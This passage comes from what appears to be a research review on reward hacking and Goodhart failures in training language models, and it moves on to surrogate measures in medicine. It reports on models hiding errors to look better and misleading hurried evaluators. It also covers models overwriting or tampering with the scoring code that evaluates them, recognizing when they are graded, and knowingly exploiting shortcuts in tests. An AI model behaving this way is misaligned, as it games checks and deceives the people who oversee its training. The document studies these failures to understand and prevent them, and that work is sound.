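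In this model, the evaluator sees an observation o, forms a belief about what really happened, and judges by the expected value under that belief. Let G be the true value and G_obs the value as it appears to the evaluator. The policy learns to maximize G_obs, which it can do by increasing the overestimation error, max(0, G_obs − G), or by reducing the underestimation error, max(0, G − G_obs).

Lang and colleagues call the first strategy deceptive inflation if it makes the policy look better than the best honest alternative, and the second overjustification if the policy gives up real value to make a good impression. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the evaluator, and the truly best policy does not also look best, any failure to learn the truly best behaviour must involve at least one of these.

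Lang and colleagues' main example is an agent that can hide error messages. Suppose that skipping an installation is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −2. An evaluator who sees an empty log believes the agent hid a failure with probability h and skipped the installation with probability 1 − h. The evaluator therefore values the empty log at −2h, so hiding an error looks better than showing it whenever h is below 0.5. Lang and colleagues derived a threshold of this kind for their own example and tested it in tiny simulated environments, not on language models. Training switched from hiding errors to honest logging exactly where they predicted.

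Suspicion can therefore prevent cheating without a single audit, but too much of it can leave the user worse off. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on a long log that the user doesn't want to read. If the evaluator is too sceptical of silence, the agent learns to produce the log every time. Costly checking can thus lead to a failure that is not exploitation in the usual sense, because the outputs are as good as they look.

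Asking more people to read the same log would not reveal either problem, because they can share the mistaken belief.

A developer who knew exactly what evaluators believed could only partly correct for it. In the first example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the evaluator would mind. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, and it found the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck. They suggest combining a few judgments based on everything that happened, which take more effort, with many quicker ones based on partial views.

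### Whether training counts as adversarial

Whether costly checking predicts adversarial Goodhart depends on what "adversarial" means. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a strict definition that requires active manipulation, so a model that happens to produce a rewarded word and then repeats it does not count as adversarial. The paper warns that its curves may not hold once models are capable of such manipulation, so the curves are a poor guide to what that manipulation would look like.

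A policy in training does fit the cobra effect, which requires only an agent rewarded on the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In the first, the agent may raise the metric through a cause the metric's designer overlooked, as with the policies that learned to write "python". In the second, it may optimize the metric so hard that a regressional or extremal failure follows, as when a policy keeps lengthening its answers. The same loss is then both extremal and adversarial.

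The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* says the mismatch between this agent-based type and the statistical ones may be unavoidable, but criticizes the type as very broad. The type covers both executives who inflate reported earnings and a simulated robot that learned to leave the room because leaving ended the episode and stopped its penalties. The robot deceived no one, and detecting what it did would have taken no effort. Manheim replied that failures involving several agents are single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

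On that view, "adversarial" describes why a measure fails, and the other labels describe how it fails. This makes the link easier to defend but harder to test, because the same fall in true reward could count as evidence for two of the three links.

The stricter definition still matters in practice. A policy that learns only by trial and error can't adopt a trick until it produces it by chance, but one that reasons about its checker could find an error before being rewarded for exploiting it. It might also behave well only when it expected an audit. The inspection model would then fail, because it assumes that every bad output is equally likely to be audited.

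### Whether checking is easier than producing

Many plans for supervising AI assume that checking work is easier than doing it. In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check when they come with suitable evidence. Most researchers believe that some of these problems are slow to solve, though nobody has proved it.

Producing something is also sometimes easier than checking it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but no one knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to confirm that a given large number is the product of exactly two primes. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

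A common reply is that the checker can demand evidence and send back any work that lacks a clear proof. Someone who produced a number by multiplying two primes can supply the primes, and someone who wrote a program can explain why it stops. For tasks where such proofs exist, the checking cost may be high only because nobody has asked for one.

It is harder to check a claim that something is absent. A programmer can prove that code has a security hole by showing the hole, but there is usually no short proof that it has none. The same is true of a plan that is supposed to contain no hidden message. A second AI could search for flaws, and a person could often confirm each one it reports easily. But if the second AI finds nothing, there may still be a flaw that is too well hidden for it to find.

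An adversary makes this much worse by choosing where the flaws go. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and a reviewer reads 50 of them at random. If a careless programmer has left 20 flaws in different functions, the reviewer has about a 64% chance of reading at least one faulty function. If an adversary has planted a single flaw, the chance is 5%. If the adversary also knows which functions the reviewer will read, the chance is zero.

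Training can produce similar results without any intent to deceive, because it reinforces whatever passes the check. Wang and colleagues generated 512 answers at each step, so a type of bad answer that appears and passes the check once in a thousand answers would earn a reward about every second step. The mistakes that remain are increasingly the ones the check misses, so a check that worked well on the initial policy's mistakes can become much less reliable.

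## What training against limited checking shows

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of decline in people who had only a few minutes to judge each answer. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model.

### Evaluators with a few minutes per answer

The experiments used two tasks with known correct answers. On QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, too little time to read the whole passage. On APPS, a set of programming problems, evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program and could write their own tests. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

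| Task | Training reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY | General reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases in the paper's abstract, 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, are in percentage points. The relative increases are about 59% and 62%. The approval rate across all outputs rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed.

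The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending 558 seconds instead of 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The training reward seems to have missed the same errors as the evaluators. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. The correlation between the correct verdicts and the evaluators' was only 0.49. When the team trained on the correct verdicts instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

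Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the reading result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models were never given the passage and that the policy was given only the beginning, which in 86–88% of cases lacked enough information to answer the question. They gave the policy and the reward model the full text, switched to a newer base model and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human study.

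Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't read everything either. This is a reasonable defence of hiding the passage from the reward model, since judges often don't open the source when checking takes a lot of time or effort. It doesn't justify hiding the passage from the policy, which couldn't do the task honestly without it. A policy that guesses between two answers is right half the time, and in the inspection model, the incentive to cheat is stronger when honest work succeeds less often. Chandna and colleagues restored the text to both models at once, so their result doesn't separate the effects of the two omissions.

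This objection also applies to the programming result, though less strongly. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The study is good evidence that training can make wrong outputs more convincing to hurried people, but the effect is probably smaller in ordinary training.

### A cheap judge and a more expensive one

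*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares two judge models that developers might choose between in practice. For each prompt, a rubric lists what a good answer should contain and gives each criterion a weight. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts never affected training. Every 25 steps, the team calculated how much of the weight of the criteria that the training judge had started to mark as met belonged to criteria that all three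 panel models rejected.

| Field | Training judge | Agreement with the panel on the initial policy's answers | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

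The medical runs showed a similar pattern on HealthBench, which was not used in training. With the cheap judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the expensive judge, the score was still rising when the run ended at 0.316. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in wrong credits under the cheap judge.

A rising share of wrong credits does not by itself prove exploitation. Suppose a judge wrongly credits 20 new criteria by chance in every 25-step window, while genuine new credits fall from 30 to 10 because the policy is learning more slowly. The wrong share rises from 40% to 67%, even though the policy has not learned to exploit the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to separate the two explanations by writing a judge's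 score as true reward plus bias plus noise, and defining reward hacking as optimization that increases the bias. Noise that averages zero can't keep pushing the average score up. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the cheap judge's average score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so the bias must have grown, at least relative to the panel.

Of 53,447 credits the judges gave wrongly, 36% went to answers that met only part of a compound criterion, 35% to answers that left something required unstated, and 29% to answers that matched the criterion too loosely, for example by covering the right topic without making the required claim. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, but the cheap judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

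The comparison can't separate price from accuracy, because the expensive judge was also more accurate. Results from other judges the team evaluated suggest that accuracy matters more. GPT-OSS-20B, which has a sixth of the expensive judge's parameters, agreed with the panel on 90–91% of criteria. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62–68%, mostly because it approved too much. Training against GPT-OSS-20B would be a useful next experiment. If wrong credits stayed level, a developer could avoid most of the problem without paying for the largest judge.

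Each combination of judge and field had only one training run, and the panel could share errors with the judges it was checking. The panel's members agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with one another.

### A better judge with an incomplete rubric

Training with the expensive judge still produced a model whose answers were worse in important ways. On the medical prompts, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the initial model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the initial model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

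Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something and 9% rewarded it for being accurate or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its results on the accuracy and omission criteria fell slightly. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the team did not change the weights and train again.

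The steady rise on HealthBench is less reassuring because HealthBench also gives 76% of its weight to including content. It therefore has the same gap as the training reward, which makes it a poor way to find that gap.

Spending more on the judge therefore made it apply the list more accurately, but the list was still incomplete. A complete list would be hard to write because a medical answer has a limited number of facts to include but countless ways to mislead. It is hard to prove that a program has no security hole for the same reason. If a developer measured checking cost as the price of a verdict, the figure would not reflect this problem.

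### When the share of accepted errors grows

Moya, Thornley and Lin give a mathematical account of such failures in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic verifier supplies the reward. They define a hack as any wrong output that the verifier accepts, and they assume the verifier never rejects a correct one.

Let p be the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those accepted outputs that are wrong, called the hacked share. Correct outputs make up p(1 − q) of the total. The average reward is p, so it doesn't measure q. If p rises from 50% to 90% while q rises from 30% to 70%, the reward nearly doubles but correct outputs fall from 35% to 27%.

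Whether q grows depends on how the groups of outputs are related inside the model. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the changes to the model's parameters that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct, hacked and rejected outputs. Under idealized training in very small steps, the hacked share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive when changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct outputs. This could happen if the policy is learning an answer format that suits a copied answer even better than a worked one. The second term comes from hacks that already earn rewards. It is never negative, and it grows with q.

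If the first term is −0.2 and the squared distance in the second is 1, the hacked share shrinks when it is below 20% and grows when it is above. A rare trick can therefore die out while a common one takes over, as happened with the rewarded phrases in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. The three directions change as the model learns, so the threshold can move during training. In simulations, correctness improved when the hacked share started at 10%, improved and then declined when it started at 30%, and declined throughout when it started at 50%.

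The team also tested a small language model on the digit-replacement task, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The model had already learned the hack from earlier training, where 30% of the examples were hacks, so the experiment shows how training amplifies a hack rather than how a model discovers one. It also provides little evidence about checks that are hard to run, since comparing every digit would have been easy.

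### What the training record leaves out

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that a developer can't reliably spot hacks by studying the rewards, outputs and parameter updates from training without further information about what is correct.

Suppose two situations have the same prompts, policy and verifier, but some accepted outputs are wrong in one and all are correct in the other. Training depends only on the verifier's verdicts, so both situations produce the same records with the same probabilities. An alarm based on the record will go off equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

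Knowing that some accepted outputs are hacks is not enough to identify them. For any accepted output, the record fits both a standard of correctness under which the output is right and another under which it is wrong. Any method of labelling the output will be wrong at least half the time under one of these standards. Similarly, no adjustment to training that relies only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct outputs, because if the hacks and correct outputs were swapped, the same adjustment would remove correct outputs and keep hacks.

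These are worst-case results, and a developer who knows something about the task can often do better. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the policy's probabilities. They had the policy write answers when given the rubric, then measured how much less probable those answers were without it. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The cheap judge's score gave no such warning because it kept rising until the end of the run, or very close to it. The proof still rules out a guarantee that the same signal will work on every task.

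Audits supply the missing information. Making the audited hacks less probable can also make correct outputs less probable, because the same parameters affect both. This happened at first in one of the simulations. Moya, Thornley and Lin therefore remove the part of this correction that would change the overall acceptance rate, so that all the probability taken from hacks goes to correct outputs.

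With this correction, the language model gave correct answers to 97.2% of test prompts when the team audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when the team audited a quarter of them. The second result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the audits cover all the hacks the policy produces. Auditing a quarter probably worked because nearly all the hacks used the same trick, so a few examples were enough to identify the direction to avoid. A policy that used many unrelated tricks would be harder to correct from a sample.

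### Exploiting checks that cost almost nothing

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can exploit a check even when checking cost is close to zero. The models had to find a logical rule that separated eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "trains with a red car go east." A program checked whether the output gave the right direction for each train in the problem. Some models listed each train's direction instead of finding a rule, and the program accepted the lists.

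A slightly stricter program catches this by renaming the trains and checking the same output again, which a real rule passes but a list of the old names fails. In a controlled experiment, the team trained two copies of the same model, one with each program. With the ordinary check, a gap between the two scores appeared partway through training and kept widening, but with the stricter check it stayed near zero. The stricter check was just as automatic as the ordinary one, so the exploitation came from a badly chosen check on a task that was easy to verify.

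Other automatic checks have similar weaknesses, and some take more resources to fix. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to protect rule-based checks of instructions added a reward model or a judge model, which takes extra memory and computing time. The fix was simpler in *Gaia2* (2026), a test suite for AI agents. An agent learned to confuse the verifier's judge model with increasingly complex text, and adding a general style check stopped it.

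In the authorization experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, costlier checking even went with less damage. The language-model judge was the only verifier that needed a model to produce each verdict, yet it did no measurable harm. In an audit after the training run, it ranked the worse of two explanations higher only 9% of the time and tended to score explanations too low. The rule that the policy exploited by padding was an ordinary program, and so was the exact check that would have prevented the padding.

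Limited checks can also have persistent errors that do little damage. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two accounts of what happens when verifiers accept wrong outputs. In one, training is fairly robust to these errors and any hacking comes from the base model, while in the other, training makes the hacking more common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found support for the first account with small programming models.

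Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a different set (about 105). The original tests accepted the same wrong programs every time they appeared, which inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But after 400 steps, the two versions of the model differed by 0.2 points on new tasks, and the data ruled out the possibility that the original tests had made the model more than about 0.75 points worse.

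The share of wrong programs that earned rewards did not grow during training, and the untrained models already wrote programs with the same errors. The wrong programs also varied from task to task, so the models may have had no general trick to learn. Before training, Zhang had estimated how often each task's tests accepted wrong programs. These estimates predicted well which tasks would give undeserved rewards (rank correlation 0.80), but not whether those rewards would do harm. Larger models or longer training might have produced a different result.

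### Whether models are still too weak to manipulate a checker

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out adversarial effects because its models were not powerful enough to carry out adversarial strategies. That assumption was reasonable for models that could only write short answers for a reward model to score, but it is no longer safe for the strongest models, or even for small ones that have access to their own checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated it. The model ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems.

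Helff and colleagues cite several reports from 2025, including work by researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which models interfered with tests or scoring code to pass. Anthropic's reports from 2026 describe the same problem in newer models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on programming problems that had no honest solution. The model cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating, which was less than any earlier Claude model.

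A marketing firm, Digital Applied (2026), summarized Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the summary, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating, and 6% of episodes were actively exploitative. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, some policies now detect grading during training.

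Independent tests also suggest that AI models often recognize when they are reward hacking. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven AI agents to build predictive models and gave them a public test score to improve. Each task contained an optional shortcut that raised this score but failed on hidden data. The agents' final solutions relied on reward hacking in 57.1% of runs. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the clear cases of reward hacking contained signs that the agent recognized the problem. A warning against shortcuts lowered the overall rate of reward hacking by only about six percentage points.

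Although these agents recognized the shortcut, they may have been pursuing only the high score they were asked for, rather than a separate goal. Pursuing that score is enough to count as the cobra-effect version of adversarial Goodhart.

Difficulty predicted exploitation better than checking cost did in several of these tests. Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts across all models on the ten easiest levels of their train problems and 458 on the ten hardest, although the same program checked every level. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid ways to cheat in text-based games and found that most models cheated more often as the games got harder, although checking who had won was equally easy at every level. This pattern fits the inspection model.

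Greater capability can also increase the harm by making a trick easier to carry out. When Arunkumar and colleagues gave a weak model more preparation before reinforcement learning, the loss in true reward caused by the exploitable rule rose from 0.017, too small to distinguish from zero, to 0.087.

### Cost or the cheap substitute

The training experiments do not show the worst results on tasks where a better check is expensive. They should if checking cost itself predicted exploitation.

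| Study | Check used in training | What a stricter check would require | Accepted errors during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, programming | The two easiest tests | Running the remaining tests | People approved more wrong programs |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | A cheap judge model | A more expensive judge model | Rose |
| Helff and colleagues | Labels of the given examples | Renaming the examples and checking again | Rose |
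| *Verifier Errors in RLVR* | The last two digits | Comparing all the digits | Rose |
| Zhang | About three tests | About 105 different tests | Stayed level |

Only the comparison of judge models involved a stricter check that was substantially more expensive. In the other studies, the researchers already had a better automatic check and left it out of training.

Another reason cost can't predict failure by itself is that the policy learns from the verdicts it receives. Once the developer has chosen a verifier and an audit rate, the price of the alternatives has no further effect on training. Predicting failure therefore requires knowing whether the policy can find errors in the cheap substitute and gain from repeating them.

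Checking cost still affects which substitute a developer chooses, and it probably affects how long exploitation lasts. No experiment has tested the second effect, but it follows from the need for audits. On the train problems, a developer who discovers the trick can fix the check in an afternoon and retest every output. On medical advice, discovering the trick and correcting it both require expert judgments.

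## Why late outcomes should cause extremal divergence, and what surrogate measures show

Delayed outcomes could do damage that checking cost does not. A developer with enough money could hire experts to check every answer during training, but if an outcome takes five years to appear, no amount of money can buy true labels for the current policy's outputs before then. A developer who keeps training in the meantime must rely on older outcomes or on a substitute that arrives sooner.

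Older outcomes can mislead because they describe the outputs of an earlier policy and over-represent cases that resolve quickly. Either way, the reward model has to extrapolate, which is the argument for linking delay to extremal divergence.

### Labels that lag behind the policy

Suppose a model recommends doses of a blood-pressure drug, and patients' outcomes take a year to observe. The developer starts with outcomes from low doses only, and among those, slightly higher doses worked better. The reward model therefore gives higher doses better scores, and training raises the recommended dose month by month. By June the model may be recommending dangerous doses, but the outcomes that arrive in June come from recommendations made a year earlier, when doses were still low.

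*Embedded Agency* warns that an extremal failure may be invisible under weak optimization and then appear with little or no warning. Delayed outcomes make this worse because any warning would have to come from the outcomes themselves. If outcomes take a year to observe and the advice becomes harmful in March, the first evidence arrives the following March, after another year of training in the same direction.

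*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a formula for k rounds of fresh labels, R = d(α − β log d + β log k), that shows roughly how much the delay could matter. Suppose a developer has one year to move a policy a total distance of d = 10, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. Before each round, the developer waits for the outcomes of the current policy's outputs, and training takes almost no time. The developer can then complete one round if outcomes take twelve months, two if they take six, and twelve if they take one.

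The developer could instead train steadily through the year, starting with outcomes for the initial policy and updating the reward model whenever a new batch of outcomes arrives. Each batch then comes from the policy as it was one round earlier, so every round after the first starts at a distance of d/k from the labelled outputs and ends at 2d/k.

| Delay | Rounds (k) | Gain in true reward if training waits | Gain if training continues |
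|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 month | 12 | 5.4 | 2.8 |

With a six-month delay, continuous training gets no benefit from new labels, because the only batch to arrive in time describes the initial policy.

These figures are only an illustration, because nobody appears to have tested the formula on delay. The formula also fails for small steps. With twelve rounds, each round covers a distance of only 0.83, and because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, the loss term adds to the gain instead of reducing it. The formula therefore gives a gain of 5.4, which is more than the gain without any overoptimization (αd, or 5). The bottom row is also doubtful because gains levelled off after about three rounds in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

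### Outcomes that resolve early

Even if the policy never changed, the outcomes available at any moment would be a biased sample. Suppose half of a model's medical advice concerns acute problems and half concerns chronic ones. After three months, the developer knows how 90% of the acute cases turned out but only 10% of the chronic ones. Acute cases supply 90% of the labels, so the reward model mostly learns what works for acute problems.

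The developer could correct for this by giving each chronic case nine times as much weight. That works only if the chronic cases that resolved early are typical of the rest, and often they aren't. Suppose the label is whether a company will go bankrupt within four years. A "yes" can be recorded on any day, but a "no" only when the four years are over. If 30 out of 100 companies go bankrupt at a steady rate over that period, seven or eight will have done so after a year, and every label so far will be a "yes". Reweighting can't help, because there are no "no" labels to reweight.

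A developer could avoid this bias towards early outcomes by using only questions whose four years are over. But the newest usable labels would then be for forecasts made four years ago, which would make the lag worse.

Label lag and reliance on early outcomes both involve extrapolation, but they should look different in training. Lag does no harm at the start, when the policy still resembles the labelled outputs, so the true reward should rise before it falls. Relying on early outcomes can push the policy in the wrong direction from the first step. For example, if a treatment relieves symptoms within a week but damages the kidneys over ten years, a reward model trained on the first month's outcomes will score it highly from the start, and the true reward may never rise.

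### When delay costs only time

If developers wait for each round's outcomes before training further, delay slows progress without making the final policy worse. Twelve rounds with a twelve-month delay take twelve years, but they should end in the same place as twelve monthly rounds. The link between late outcomes and extremal divergence therefore depends on developers continuing to train while the outcomes are still unknown. Competition and deadlines make this likely, but these are facts about developers that can't be inferred from the task.

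Stopping sooner also helps. In the example with a twelve-month delay, the true reward peaks at a distance of about 4.5, with a gain of 0.9. A developer who stopped there would train less than half as far and more than double the final gain.

Another safeguard is to stay close to outputs with known outcomes. *Embedded Agency* describes a method called quantilization, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction f of a trusted set of outputs. If the average error in the trusted set is at most c, the chosen output's score exceeds its true value by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.02, this limit is 0.2 when picking from the top 10% and 2 when picking from the top 1%. For a task with late outcomes, the trusted set could be old outputs whose outcomes are all known. The developer gives up some improvement to get this guarantee, which depends on an accurate estimate of c.

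### Noise and exploitation during the wait

Delay can also produce the kinds of failure that, under the hypothesis, come from label noise and checking cost. A patient's health five years after receiving advice depends on the advice, but also on accidents, jobs and other illnesses. Suppose the advice contributes a variance of 1 to the outcome and unrelated events add an independent variance of 1 each year. If a developer selects advice by its measured outcome, the regressional slope is 0.5 after one year and only 0.17 after five. A later measurement may reflect more of what matters, but it is also a noisier label.

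Delay also lets an agent collect a reward before the harm appears. A loan officer who earns a bonus for each approved loan has already collected it by the time any borrowers default. In the inspection model, a bad outcome that arrives after training ends has the same effect as an audit rate of zero, because it can no longer affect the policy.

### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

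Developers who can't wait for a late outcome often use a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for it. Medical researchers have studied surrogates for decades, because a trial that counts deaths can take many years. They once tended to accept any measure that correlated well with the true outcome. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a stricter standard. A test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome.

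In practice, this requires that once we know a patient's surrogate history, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the risk of death. If λ is the death rate at time t, S the history of the surrogate and x the treatment, the condition is

λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S).

The surrogate must also help to predict death. Otherwise, a treatment could change the surrogate without having any bearing on survival.

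The condition is hard to meet. Prentice considers using "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death in mammography trials. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside the category have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women inside it have the same risk whether or not they attended screening. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

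The same paper covers outcomes that are known early, such as deaths in the first two years. These can stand in for all deaths only if the treatments make no difference to death rates after that. A treatment whose side effects cause deaths after two years would fail this condition, however many early deaths the researchers counted.

Whether a surrogate is valid also depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. In machine learning, every update to a policy is in effect a new treatment, so evidence that a surrogate worked for an earlier policy does not establish that it works for the updated one.

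### The surrogate index and what optimization does to it

A single early measure rarely captures everything that matters, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method uses a historical dataset and an experimental one. Both record the early measures, but only the historical data include late outcomes, and only the experimental data include who received the treatment. The researchers use the historical data to predict the late outcome from the early measures, and this prediction is the surrogate index. They then compare the average index of treated and untreated people in the experiment.

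For example, suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each mathematics point predicts $50 more in annual earnings and each reading point predicts $30, the estimated effect on earnings is $260 a year.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They set aside the late outcomes for one site, Riverside, and used data from three other sites to predict them. The first six quarters were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the full nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than that of the estimate made by waiting for the actual outcomes, equivalent to having 2.4 times as many participants. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) offers the explanation that a valid index discards irrelevant variation in the late outcome, which fits the argument about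 noise.

The method rests on three assumptions, and training a policy against the index threatens two of them.

| Assumption | What it requires | What optimization can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Treated and untreated people are comparable once background facts are taken into account | Little, if the developer assigns versions of the policy at random |
| Surrogacy | The early measures capture everything about the treatment that affects the late outcome | Find ways to raise the measures without improving the outcome |
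| Comparability | The early measures predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets, and the historical data cover every value that occurs in the experiment | Push the measures to values for which nobody has yet seen an outcome |

A failure of comparability is extremal when training pushes the measures outside the historical range, while a failure of surrogacy is usually causal or adversarial. Athey and colleagues give the example of using clicks on an advertisement as a surrogate for purchases. Clicks predict purchases if the historical data come from informative advertisements, but a clickbait advertisement raises clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, probably reduces the error, but training a policy on the combined index would reward it for raising both measures.

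Surrogacy can fail even without such tricks. People who already like a product tend to use it more in the first week and stay customers longer. Historical data will therefore exaggerate how much extra use in the first week would keep other people from leaving. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden common causes like this can make a surrogate misleading even when the treatment works entirely through the early measures. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change improves the surrogate but worsens the late outcome.

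Athey and colleagues prove that the core assumptions have no testable implications in these two datasets, so a developer may not learn that they have failed until the late outcomes arrive. The exception is the requirement that the historical data cover the experimental values of the early measures. Both datasets contain those measures, so a developer can check for extrapolation without waiting. Extrapolation is the failure that the hypothesis predicts for late outcomes, yet it is the one that a developer has the best chance of noticing early.

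The choice of surrogate matters in practice too. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, the index used little more than the first month of data, yet its estimates of a treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of revenue. But a targeting rule that maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing rule. The delay was the same however those months were used, so delay alone could not have predicted the difference.

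### A heart drug that improved the surrogate

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known case of a failed surrogate. People with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The trial tested whether drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives.

Doctors first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra heartbeats, the surrogate measure. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), one of three drugs did so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and those 1,727 were then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, which Journal Watch (1991) summarized, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on the placebo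 had died.

This was not extremal Goodhart. Having few extra beats is common, so the drugs kept the surrogate within the range doctors had already seen. The selection was also mild, since picking the best of three samples gives a KL divergence of only about 0.43, while the best-of-n curves in the gold reward model experiment extend to about 10.

The failure was causal. Extra beats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them with these drugs did not remove the danger, and the drugs caused deaths through a pathway that, in Prentice's terms, bypassed the surrogate. *Embedded Agency* suggests that causal failures tend to begin at lower levels of optimization than extremal ones, which fits this case because the harm began with ordinary use of the drugs. Stopping training early or staying close to familiar outputs would therefore offer little protection against a failure like this.

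The trial's result may not hold for other patients either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went too far in applying it to other heart conditions, since the trial enrolled only people who had recently survived a heart attack, and that there is little evidence for a wider ban on flecainide.

### Feedback after a simulated outcome

The most direct AI evidence comes from comparing feedback given before and after the evaluator learns what happened. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. A simulated customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant could see which products had it. The customer scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the feature, and up to 1 for buying one with it, depending on how close its price was to that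 of the cheapest suitable option.

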